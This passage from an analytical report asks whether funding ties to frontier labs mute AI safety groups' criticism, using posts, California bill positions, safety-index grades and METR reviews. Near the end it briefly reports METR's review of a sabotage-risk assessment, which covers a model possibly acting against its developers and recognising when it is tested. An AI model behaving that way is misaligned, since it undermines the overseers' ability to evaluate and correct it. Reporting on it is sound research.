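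OpenAI was in the news again in the September period. On September 25 its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two other senior leaders announced that they were leaving, and Reuters reported that the company planned to remove its business from its nonprofit board's control. On September 29 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that OpenAI had opposed. Six of the nine posts are from September 25 and 26, before the veto, so most of the nine are more likely to be about the departures and the restructuring plan than about the veto. Two others are from the days just after the veto.

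### Which labs the posts criticize

A post's date can suggest which lab it is about but can't prove it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), a roundup of reactions to the resignations and the exit agreements, quotes Nanda calling the agreements "absolutely outrageous behaviour from OpenAI", probably in the post of May 17. A post by Bilawal Sidhu, who hosts The TED AI Show, appeared on the day of the Toner interview and is probably about it. Casper's post of May 21 falls in the same three weeks, but Anthropic published a major interpretability paper that day, and the Casper essay on the list is about that paper. Assigning every post from the period to OpenAI would therefore probably misclassify Casper's.

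Sidhu may be on a list of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees because of his guest, Helen Toner. Toner worked at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy helped to set up. CSET's *Helen Toner at TED2024* (2024) gives her title as director of strategy and foundational research grants. If Sidhu's post was included for that reason, it contains Toner's criticism but comes from Sidhu's account, and a researcher would need a rule for deciding whose statement it is.

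It matters which lab a post is about, because the financial and family ties around Open Philanthropy in 2024 were mainly to Anthropic. A grantee anxious about those ties would have had little reason to soften criticism of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Thirty denunciations of OpenAI would therefore be weaker evidence that the ties don't mute criticism than three denunciations of Anthropic. Casper's essay is the only link on the list whose title names Anthropic.

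Nanda's case is even stranger, because Nanda works at Google DeepMind, which also competes with OpenAI. People at one lab often criticize another. In July 2025, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for publishing no safety research, as Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. One of the researchers had hesitated to post because they worked at a competitor. A study that counted criticism of any lab would rate such people as very independent, even though each has a strong tie to a lab they may never have criticized.

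### What the examples can establish

The list shows that Open Philanthropy's money does not completely silence grantees. At least a dozen people who depend on it criticized labs in public in 2024, some of them repeatedly, as did Open Philanthropy's own staff. There was more criticism than the list includes, since it is incomplete even for the people on it. For example, Mowshowitz quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the safety group Palisade Research, lamenting that OpenAI had lost its second generation of safety leaders. The list omits this statement. Ladish wrote it before Leike's explanation of May 17, and his two listed posts have other dates, March 8 and May 23.

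The list cannot show the rate of criticism, because nobody recorded how much else these 16 people posted, or how many of Open Philanthropy's other grantees posted nothing critical all year. The same list could result whether few grantees criticized labs or most did. Suppose that 300 people worked at grantees with an interest in AI. If the 13 grantees on the list were the only critics among them, about 4% would have criticized a lab. If the colleague stopped looking after the first 13 and another 150 had also done so, the figure would be 54%.

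There is also no matching list for groups without ties to frontier labs. A colleague could presumably have found 27 critical posts by PauseAI US staff in an afternoon, but the dispute is over how much easier that search would have been than one for posts by staff of a group with ties.

The timing also weakens the evidence. In late May 2024, criticizing OpenAI carried about as little risk as it ever has. Altman had publicly said he was embarrassed by the exit agreements, and people with no connection to AI safety were attacking them, so even someone who normally holds back for fear of a funder or a lab could join in. Criticism that nobody else is making is riskier, so it is better evidence of whether a tie is holding someone back. Only six of the 27 posts come from outside the two periods. This clustering could have innocent explanations, though. People comment when there is news, and anyone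 asked to recall examples of criticism, as happened in compiling this list, would think of the big scandals first.

### What a proper count would need

No content analysis, sentiment study or language-model coding of AI safety groups' public statements about frontier labs seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest work studies other subjects. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), for example, collects AI safety research papers using a list of 35 labs, along with individual authors. It covers FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI, as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Including them all is reasonable in a study of a research field, but a study of criticism would have to separate the frontier labs from the groups that might criticize them, and would need newsletters, testimony and press releases as well as papers.

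Researchers have to choose the organizations before reading their statements. Otherwise they will tend to include groups they remember as outspoken or timid. The list should keep groups that closed during the period, because a critic that lost its funding and shut down is exactly the kind of case at issue in the debate over whether lab ties mute criticism. For each group, researchers would collect every official statement over several years, whatever its subject. They could also collect senior employees' personal posts if they kept them in a separate file.

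The next step is to write a codebook, a set of rules that readers use to classify each statement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is a useful model, though it grades companies and not their critics. Its rubric breaks vague promises into things a reader can look for. For instance, a general commitment to advance safety research becomes the question of whether a company produces research or tools for safeguards and safety evaluations. The rubric also specifies what doesn't count, such as, for one item, a project that only gathers the public's opinions and has no educational component. A codebook for criticism would need similar exclusions. It would have to specify whether a call for regulation is criticism when it mentions no lab's conduct, whether a newsletter that passes on someone else's complaint counts as making it, and whether a thread of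 ten posts is one statement or ten.

At a minimum, readers would code each statement's target, its severity (how bad the alleged conduct is) and its specificity (whether it identifies something a particular lab did). Statements often rate high on severity but low on specificity, or the reverse, as three real examples show.

| Statement | Channel | Target | Severity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
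| Nanda on the exit agreements, as quoted by Mowshowitz | Personal X account | OpenAI | High | High |
| Muehlhauser's view that frontier companies create enormous risks and take inadequate precautions | Personal forum post | All frontier companies | High | Low |
| Bowen and colleagues on vague safety reports | Position paper by FAR AI staff | Leading labs as a group | Moderate | High on the practice, low on who is to blame |

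Muehlhauser's sentence is as harsh as anything on the list, but it wouldn't embarrass any particular company, and people at each lab can tell themselves it is about the others. If ties to labs do reduce criticism, organizations may well keep making general statements like this one but stop making specific complaints about named companies. Scoring statements only by severity would miss that change.

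Counting negative words, as the study of comments on federal rules did, would work badly here. One of the reactions Mowshowitz collected was a joke that the Superalignment leaders must have left because they had finished the job in ten months instead of four years. A word count would probably score it as praise for OpenAI. Current language models can recognize such jokes and make it affordable to classify everything that fifty organizations have published. The best of these models come from the companies under discussion, which could bias the results. To address this, researchers could replace each lab's name with a neutral label before the model reads a statement, run models from several labs, and compare the results with those of human readers.

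### Agreement between coders

Two people applying the same codebook will sometimes disagree, and if they disagree often, the counts mean little. Simple percentage agreement is a poor check, because two coders who guess will also agree some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of statements on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two coders read 100 statements. They both call 20 critical and 60 not critical. They disagree on the other 20, and each coder calls ten of those critical. They agree on 80% of the statements, but because each labels 30 critical and 70 not critical, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58). Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Content analysts commonly want a kappa near 0.8 before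 they rely on a code.

Coders also should not know which organization wrote a statement. A coder who believes that Anthropic's donors have bought the field's loyalty will rate a grantee's criticism as mild, but might rate the same paragraph as harsh if PauseAI US had published it.

### Counts and rates

Different denominators can give contradictory answers even when every statement is coded correctly. The invented figures below show one year's output from a large tied group and a small untied one.

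| | Tied group | Untied group |
|---|---|---|
| All official statements | 200 | 30 |
| Statements about a lab | 50 | 30 |
| Statements critical of a lab | 20 | 12 |
| Critical share of all statements | 10% | 40% |
| Critical share of statements about a lab | 40% | 40% |

The tied group made 20 critical statements and the untied group made 12, but critical statements make up four times as large a share of the untied group's output. Among statements about labs, the two groups are critical equally often. Their overall shares differ because the tied group spends three-quarters of its output on other subjects. The tie may or may not explain that choice of subjects.

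A raw count of critical statements favors large, well-funded groups because they publish more of everything. A funder who wants to show that its grantees speak freely will naturally use this measure, since a list of examples amounts to a raw count. The share of all statements that are critical is better for detecting muting because it also falls when a group shifts to other subjects. But if the tied group started a daily newsletter on AI news, its critical share would fall sharply even if it criticized labs as often as before. Critical statements per employee would be a sensible check, because headcount is harder to inflate than output.

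Researchers should also calculate each rate separately for scandals and for ordinary weeks. If tied groups criticized labs as often as untied ones during events like those of May 2024 but stopped for the rest of the year, while untied groups continued, an annual average would partly hide the difference. In ordinary weeks, a group has to decide for itself that a lab deserves criticism, and hardly anyone would notice if it said nothing.

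## Positions on SB 1047 and later bills

When a legislature considers a bill to regulate frontier labs, every AI safety organization can take a position on the same text at the same time. In California, committee staff write an analysis of the bill before a hearing and list at the end the organizations that have registered a position with the committee. These lists are public, so anyone can also check which organizations are missing.

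The best records of organizations' positions come from two bills by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and SB 53 became law a year later. Few AI safety groups could have missed SB 1047, since the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote shortly before the veto that no other state effort on AI had generated as much discussion and controversy.

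### What the two bills required

SB 1047 went through many versions. The June 2024 version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The largest models at the time had used about a tenth as many operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training and be able to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure doing $500 million of damage.

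SB 53 is much less demanding. It mainly requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. Staff of the same committee called it "a very light-touch approach" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

| | SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | SB 53 (September 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must give reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk; goes to a state regulator | Developer sets its own standards and publishes them |
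| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Mandatory from 2028 | None |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model costing $100 million, SB 1047's ceiling for a first violation would have been $10 million, ten times that of SB 53.

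Both bills changed under pressure from the industry. Fortune (2024) reported that in August 2024 Wiener dropped SB 1047's proposed state regulator and replaced criminal penalties for lying to the government with civil ones. The ban on dangerous releases stayed, and the start of outside audits moved up to 2026, according to the bill's text in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). An earlier version of SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns. They also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, so SB 53 does not protect outside auditors or red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

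### Where the labs stood

No frontier lab appears under its own name on the committee lists for SB 1047 from spring 2024. Trade associations registered instead, but their positions do not reliably reflect those of their members. Anthropic belonged to TechNet, which opposed SB 1047 and later said it would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it, but Anthropic itself supported SB 53.

OpenAI criticized SB 1047 and had lobbyists registered to work on it, as Ghaffary reported in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (2024). The Verge quoted a Google spokesperson thanking Newsom for the veto. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also a frontier lab, backed the bill but said doing so was a "tough call".

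Anthropic raised specific concerns about SB 1047 and asked for changes, some of which Wiener made. In August 2024 it wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. It still declined to explicitly support or oppose the bill, according to Fortune (2024).

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In a letter to the Assembly, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and said the requirements would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other labs already followed. A safety group with ties to Anthropic therefore risked little by supporting SB 53. Supporting SB 1047 in the spring of 2024 was riskier, because Anthropic did not judge that bill beneficial until August.

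### Who registered

Three organizations sponsored SB 1047, which in California means they helped bring the bill forward and campaigned for it. They were the youth group Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The table compares registered positions in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) with those on the two Assembly lists. MATS is a training program for new safety researchers, Apart Research runs short research competitions, and Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behavior.

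| Organization | Closest documented tie | SB 1047, Senate, April 2024 | SB 1047, Assembly, June 2024 | SB 53, Assembly, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Its parent charity took grants from OpenAI's nonprofit and Open Philanthropy | Sponsor | Sponsor | Not listed |
| Redwood Research | Open Philanthropy grants | Support | Support | Support |
| FAR AI | Open Philanthropy grants | Support | Support | Not listed |
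| MATS | Not established | Support | Support | Not listed |
| Apart Research | Not established | Support | Support | Support |
| Future of Life Institute | Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, co-founded it | Support | Not listed | Support |
| METR | Access to models | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Apollo Research | Access to models | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| MIRI | Past donations from Tallinn | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
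| PauseAI US | None found | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The committees don't record who funds the groups on their lists. To classify MATS and Apart Research, someone would have to search their grant records for the months before each hearing, because only a tie that already existed could have affected either group's decision.

The first three rows are the best evidence here against the muting hypothesis. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Redwood and FAR AI all backed SB 1047 before Anthropic judged it beneficial. If money from people with a stake in Anthropic had made these groups unwilling to oppose the company, they could have declined to endorse the bill without consequence. Muehlhauser had claimed that Open Philanthropy's grantees regularly propose policies that nearly all the frontier companies seem to oppose. Support for SB 1047 is a good example, and these endorsements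 are official positions, unlike most of the posts his colleague collected.

This evidence has limits, though. Open Philanthropy's governance staff wanted stronger regulation themselves, so a grantee that endorsed SB 1047 may have been pleasing its funder. The lists also can't show whether a group would have campaigned harder with different funding. Registering a position may take only a letter, whereas sponsoring a bill can take months of work.

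The bottom rows of the table show why support is a poor measure of independence. PauseAI US has no known tie and wants much stricter rules than SB 1047 contained, yet it is missing from the lists, while several Open Philanthropy grantees are on them. It is more likely that the missing groups had other reasons for not registering than that ties make groups more willing to regulate labs, as the table alone would suggest.

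### Names that come and go

The Future of Life Institute was on the Senate's list in April 2024 but not on the Assembly's in June. A researcher with only the Assembly's list might wrongly conclude that the institute had stayed out of the debate, or that someone had persuaded it to withdraw.

The Future of Life Institute (2024) paid for a full-page advertisement urging Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. The day after he vetoed it, the institute published a statement in which it complained of "intense pushback from Big Tech" and of false claims by people with financial motives.

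Five other supporters on the Senate's lists that spring were also missing from the Assembly's: the Foresight Institute, ForHumanity, the AI company Imbue, the Iron Workers union and the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce. At least two of them had not changed their minds. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors still named Imbue and the Iron Workers as members of their coalition. The analyses don't explain the omissions. The most likely reason is clerical, such as a group writing to the Senate committee but not sending a separate letter to the Assembly's.

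The SB 53 lists, dated two days apart, have similar gaps. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists positions that staff verified on September 9 and omits Anthropic, which is on the Assembly's list of September 11. Six supporters on the Senate's list, including the Omidyar Network and the California Democratic Party, are missing from the Assembly's. The California Chamber of Commerce went from "opposed" on one list to "oppose unless amended" on the other. Assembly staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to respond to amendments from the previous week.

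The Assembly's list of 56 names also has separate entries for Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice. These all appear to be names for one sponsor, so a simple count of the list would include it three times.

It is therefore hard to infer much from the absence of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR AI and MATS from the SB 53 lists. Only 10 of the 39 supporters on the Assembly's June list for SB 1047 appear on its SB 53 list, even after allowing for changes of name. The missing 29 include investment firms, software startups and student groups, and it is hard to see how a lab could have kept them all from registering support. This makes the Action Fund's absence less suspicious than it looks, even though it was the main safety group behind SB 1047 and SB 53 was that bill's successor. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, but the Secure AI Project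 replaced the Action Fund as a sponsor of SB 53 and presumably recruited supporters from its own contacts.

### Lab employees who broke with their employers

Lab employees have stronger ties to a lab than any nonprofit does, since the company pays their salaries and they often own its stock. In September 2024, while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), the signatories believed that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks.

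OpenAI employees who signed the statement publicly contradicted their company on a bill it was lobbying over, so even a salary from a lab doesn't stop everyone from opposing its policies. But many thousands of employees at the four companies didn't sign, and the signatures don't measure how many of them agreed but were afraid to sign. The total also combines current employees with former ones, who had less to lose. Anthropic employees risked much less by signing than OpenAI employees did, because Anthropic had already said that the bill would probably do more good than harm. A proper analysis would count current employees of each company separately.

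In an open letter of August 2024, two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), accused OpenAI of choosing to "fearmonger and offer excuses" about SB 1047. They contrasted this with Anthropic, which had named its concerns and then acknowledged that the amended bill was likely beneficial. But they also disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested. Few statements about the bill were as useful for testing independence as this letter, because its writers identified a point on which they wanted more than the most sympathetic lab would accept.

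### Reasons for staying off the list

American tax law limits how much charities can lobby. A charity that chooses to follow a spending test may spend up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying and smaller shares of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. These limits can prevent a charity from running a campaign, but a short letter of support costs almost nothing. Redwood and FAR AI are charities, and both registered positions on the bill. The limits therefore better explain why a separate action fund sponsored SB 1047 than why another group was silent.

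Tax law bars private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying, so a charity that relies on foundation grants for particular projects may have little money it can spend on influencing a bill. Such a charity would have a tie through its funding and would lobby less, but because of tax law rather than fear of the funder.

Being outside the United States might also discourage a group from taking a position on a California bill. Apollo Research was based in London when the legislature debated SB 1047. But the KIRA Center, a German think tank, supported SB 1047, and the Dutch Existential Risk Observatory and the Israeli group ALTER supported SB 53.

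Evaluators have a better excuse for not taking sides. METR and Apollo need both labs and governments to trust their test results, and endorsing or opposing a bill could damage that trust. SB 1047 would also have required labs to hire outside auditors, so an evaluator that endorsed it might have seemed to be lobbying for customers. But fear of losing access to models would produce the same silence. METR's work still helped the bill's supporters. The Center for AI Safety's letter to the Senate committee quoted METR's warning that it was "no longer obvious" that the next models would be unable to copy themselves or cause a catastrophe. METR had publicly made an argument for regulation without endorsing a particular law.

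SB 53 offers one way to tell whether evaluators stay silent on bills out of neutrality or fear of the labs. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, which would have covered evaluators. Even a strict policy of neutrality would hardly have stopped evaluators from objecting to that change alone. If those with access to unreleased models stayed silent while auditors without such access protested, fear would become a more plausible explanation.

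A group may also stay off a list because it thinks a bill is too weak. MIRI wants frontier development halted, and might reasonably have decided that a bill requiring safety plans for continued development was not worth its time. California committees list groups under support, support if amended, oppose unless amended, or oppose, and none of these categories shows whether a group wants a stronger or a weaker bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Oakland Privacy were both "support if amended" on the Assembly's list for SB 1047, but a lab that wanted lighter penalties could have chosen the same category.

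### Distance from the labs

Support for a bill is a poor measure of independence when a lab supports the bill too. A better measure is how far a group's position is from that of the lab it has a tie to. Give support a score of +2, support if amended +1, no position 0, oppose unless amended −1 and oppose −2. Then

distance = group's score − lab's score

A positive distance means the group favored the bill more than the lab did. Redwood supported both California bills, so counting support alone would treat its two positions as equally independent. On SB 1047, Redwood's distance from OpenAI was 2 − (−2) = 4. Its distance from Anthropic was zero on SB 53 and either 1 or 2 on SB 1047, depending on how one scores Anthropic's August 2024 letter, which was favorable but did not endorse the bill.

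The muting hypothesis predicts that a tie moves a group's position closer to the lab's. For a group with ties to Anthropic, that would have meant less enthusiasm for SB 1047 and more for SB 53. Supporting SB 53 was the position most convenient for Anthropic, so a researcher who expected muted groups to avoid every bill would mistake that support for evidence of independence. As with public criticism, a group's positions have to be compared with those of the lab it is tied to.

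Distance still depends on a single score for each bill, which is misleading for groups like MIRI. If MIRI registers no position because it wants something stricter, its score of 0 is closer to OpenAI's score than Redwood's is. Researchers could avoid this by comparing positions on individual provisions. For SB 53, they could check whether a group asked legislators to restore the audits, or objected when legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

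Groups' letters to committees contain details that the lists of positions leave out. The Future of Life Institute is listed simply as "support" in April 2024, but its letter to the Senate committee also criticized a provision letting the state accept private donations for CalCompute, a public computing center that SB 1047 would have created. The institute warned that the money would probably come from the companies the bill was supposed to regulate, and that relying on it could "implicitly facilitate regulatory capture", meaning that the state might come to serve those companies' interests. It asked Wiener to limit donors' influence and to use public money where possible.

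### Bills after SB 53

Later bills could provide a harder test of groups' independence, but there is less evidence of the positions groups took on them. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives labs 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's 15 days. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies and had organized a petition for SB 1047, praised the vote and urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the act. One supporter is not enough to compare groups with and without ties to labs.

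Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. SB 53 lost its audit requirement, so support for SB 315 might distinguish groups that wanted audits from those content with Anthropic's preferred level of regulation, unless Anthropic backed SB 315 too. Witness slips, the forms that organizations can file in Illinois to support or oppose a bill, are a useful record of their positions.

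Anthropic and its allies on SB 53 could disagree about federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws. The US Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill in July 2025, but the idea persisted. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that federal rules would ideally replace "a patchwork of state regulations". Industry associations had made a similar argument against SB 1047. A safety group that wanted to keep strict state laws even after Congress acted would disagree with Anthropic on an issue the company cares about.

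The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be an even harder test. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026 to outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause advanced AI development. An organization that took money from lab shareholders and endorsed the act would be asking Congress to destroy much of the value of its donors' shares. Refusing to endorse it would prove little, because many critics of the labs also think a ban is unworkable or unwise. Congress doesn't publish lists like California's, and federal lobbying reports list the bills an organization worked on but don't have to include its position. Researchers would need to collect press releases and letters, which has the same problems as counting public statements.

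### Too few groups for a firm answer

Researchers would have very few AI safety organizations to compare even if the records were perfect. Roughly a third of the 39 supporters on the Assembly's list for SB 1047 were AI safety organizations. The others included a large labor union, several startups and Chapman University.

Suppose a researcher has good records for 20 tied groups and 10 untied ones. Ten of the tied groups (50%) and eight of the untied groups (80%) support a strict bill. The gap of 30 percentage points looks like substantial evidence that ties mute criticism. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of getting a result at least this unusual by chance if ties made no difference.

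The test keeps the totals fixed at 18 supporters among 30 groups. If support had nothing to do with ties, the 10 untied groups would be like a random draw from the 30. The probability that such a draw contains exactly k supporters is

P(k) = C(18, k) × C(12, 10 − k) / C(30, 10)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The probability of exactly 8 supporters is 0.096, of 9 is 0.019 and of 10 is 0.001, which makes about 0.117 for 8 or more. A two-sided test also includes outcomes in the opposite direction that are no more likely than the observed one. Here those are draws with 4 or fewer supporters, which add 0.118. The resulting p-value is about 0.24. In other words, a result this unusual would turn up about one time in four even if ties had no effect.

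Researchers conventionally look for a p-value below 0.05. Doubling the number of groups, to 40 tied and 20 untied, would lower it to about 0.03 if the percentages stayed the same. But there may not be that many organizations that follow state legislation, and adding more bills would help less than it seems to, since the same groups would mostly take the same side each time.

With so few groups, a single clerical error can also change the conclusion. Suppose a ninth untied group supported the bill but, like the Future of Life Institute, was missing from the committee's list. Counting that group as a supporter would raise support among untied groups from 80% to 90% and lower the p-value from 0.24 to 0.049. A researcher who used the uncorrected list would report no significant difference, while one who had also read the newspaper advertisements would report that tied groups were significantly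 less likely to support the bill.

Fisher's test also assumes that each group decided independently, and they probably didn't. Assembly staff quote a joint letter supporting SB 1047 from a coalition of labs, startups and other organizations. If one organizer persuaded a dozen groups to sign, their signatures should count as closer to one decision than twelve, and the true uncertainty is greater than the p-value indicates.

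## How tied and untied groups judged the same models, policies and events

Everyone criticizes a lab more in a year when it behaves badly, so a change in the amount of criticism may only reflect a change in the lab. Comparing what several groups wrote about the same model, policy or event avoids this problem. Suppose the harshness of group g's verdict on an object x is the sum of three parts:

V(g, x) = F(x) + S(g) + M(g, x)

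A group's verdict on a model, policy or event depends on how much criticism it deserves, how strict the group is with every lab, and how the group's tie to the responsible lab, if any, affects its judgment. Comparing two groups' verdicts on the same thing removes the first factor, because it is the same for both. The groups may still differ in strictness, so it also helps to check whether a tied group is just as mild about rival labs. The comparison assumes that both groups know the same facts, which is often false when one of them has inside access.

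### The AI Safety Index

The broadest published judgement of the labs is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered public documents and survey answers from five of the nine companies, and sorted this evidence by company and indicator. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

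The table compares the results for Anthropic and OpenAI with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier.

| Area | Anthropic 2025 | Anthropic 2026 | OpenAI 2025 | OpenAI 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | B- | B | C |
| Safety frameworks | C | B- | C | C+ |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | F | D+ |
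| Governance and accountability | A- | B | C- | C |
| Information sharing | A- | B+ | B | B- |
| Overall score (4.0 is an A) | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.10 | 2.28 |

Google DeepMind came third in 2026 with 2.01. Meta got a D+, and the remaining five companies got a D- or an F.

The institute is linked to Anthropic through its co-founder Tallinn, an investor in the company. It says it chose panelists without conflicts of interest, but it publishes their affiliations, not their funders. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which sponsored both California bills, and Robert Trager holds a post at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. The other panelists are professors Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng. Muehlhauser counted several graders of an earlier edition as Open Philanthropy grantees, so some current panelists may well have funding ties too.

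The institute keeps panelists' individual grades confidential, so researchers can't check whether those with ties to Anthropic's investors graded the company higher than their colleagues did on the same evidence. But we can estimate how biased a panelist would have to be to put Anthropic first. Suppose four experts grade each area and one of them always inflates Anthropic's grade by a full letter. Anthropic's overall score would rise by 0.25, which is less than its 0.38 lead over OpenAI. To create the whole lead, that expert would have to inflate Anthropic's grade by about one and a half letters in all six areas. If most of the panel shared the bias, each of them would have to inflate the grades by much less.

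The overall letter grades are more sensitive to small scoring changes than the ranking is. A company gets a B- at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. If one of four experts had graded Anthropic one letter higher in a single area, its overall grade would have been a B-.

Anthropic may also have ranked first partly because of its openness. The panel can mostly judge only what companies disclose, and the institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A lab that publishes a lot gives graders more to approve of, but also more to criticize.

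The panel did criticize Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. Few accusations in this field are as severe or as specific. An institute co-founded by an Anthropic investor published this one in its summary of key findings, which is good evidence that the investor's tie does not stop the institute from criticizing the company.

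In the 2026 survey, the institute also began asking labs about their ties to the outside evaluators who test their models. It asked about money and governance roles, and whether the evaluator depends on the lab commercially. If labs answer these questions every year, researchers will have dated records of ties, which they now have to reconstruct from tax filings and websites.

### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

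SaferAI, whose main funder is Tallinn, scores companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation and nuclear power, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. For the 2025 edition of the index, it analyzed the companies' safety frameworks for the institute, and Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C in that area. For the 2026 edition, it supplied its indicators and evidence, but the panel did all the scoring and gave Anthropic a B- and OpenAI a C+. Anthropic therefore did better relative to OpenAI when SaferAI had less influence, which is the opposite of what we would expect if Tallinn's money had made SaferAI generous to Anthropic. This is only weak evidence, because both companies revised their frameworks between editions.

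Zach Stein-Perlman graded labs' safety work on the website AI Lab Watch, which he last updated on September 15, 2025. The site therefore contains no judgement of anything the labs did in 2026. A researcher comparing responses to a 2026 event could mistake the lack of updates for caution.

### What evaluators with access found

Outside critics can read what a lab publishes, but an evaluator such as METR may also see unreleased models and internal documents. METR takes no money from labs, though it uses free computing credits from them and receives grants that Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models and marks 12 as partnerships with the developer. The other three, made without company involvement, all cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Readers therefore can't use the list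 to compare METR's verdicts on OpenAI or Anthropic models with and without the lab's help.

METR's sharpest disagreement with a lab concerned Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) answered in May: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

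Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance of less than 50%. Sixteen such answers would be compatible with a 40% chance, which is not very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also reports that five employees gave higher answers and that Anthropic asked them to clarify. Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so.

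METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By then the model had been public for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science, and METR had its own test results. A study that recorded only whether the evaluator agreed with the lab would leave out METR's rejection of the lab's argument.

METR's labels also make the disagreement harder to see. It called its main objections "significant", a term for problems that don't affect the key conclusion, and reserved "critical" for those that do. It didn't call any problem in this review "critical", but wrote that it might have had to without the outside evidence. Technical reviewers write this way about everyone, so their mild wording is poor evidence of fear.

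In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR similarly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major objections. Anthropic's tests of the model's behavior might be unreliable because the model may recognize when someone is testing it. Anthropic also had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own, and relied heavily on the same survey of 16 people.

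While METR was working on this review, Anthropic revised its report. METR's updated review dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with them. METR also wrote two versions of the research automation review, and the second left out the complaint about the miscounted survey answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct it. METR published both versions each time, but many reviewers would publish only the last one. A researcher counting criticisms in final versions would then miss the faults an evaluator had persuaded a lab to fix, and so give the evaluator too little credit.

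### Findings that can be written two ways

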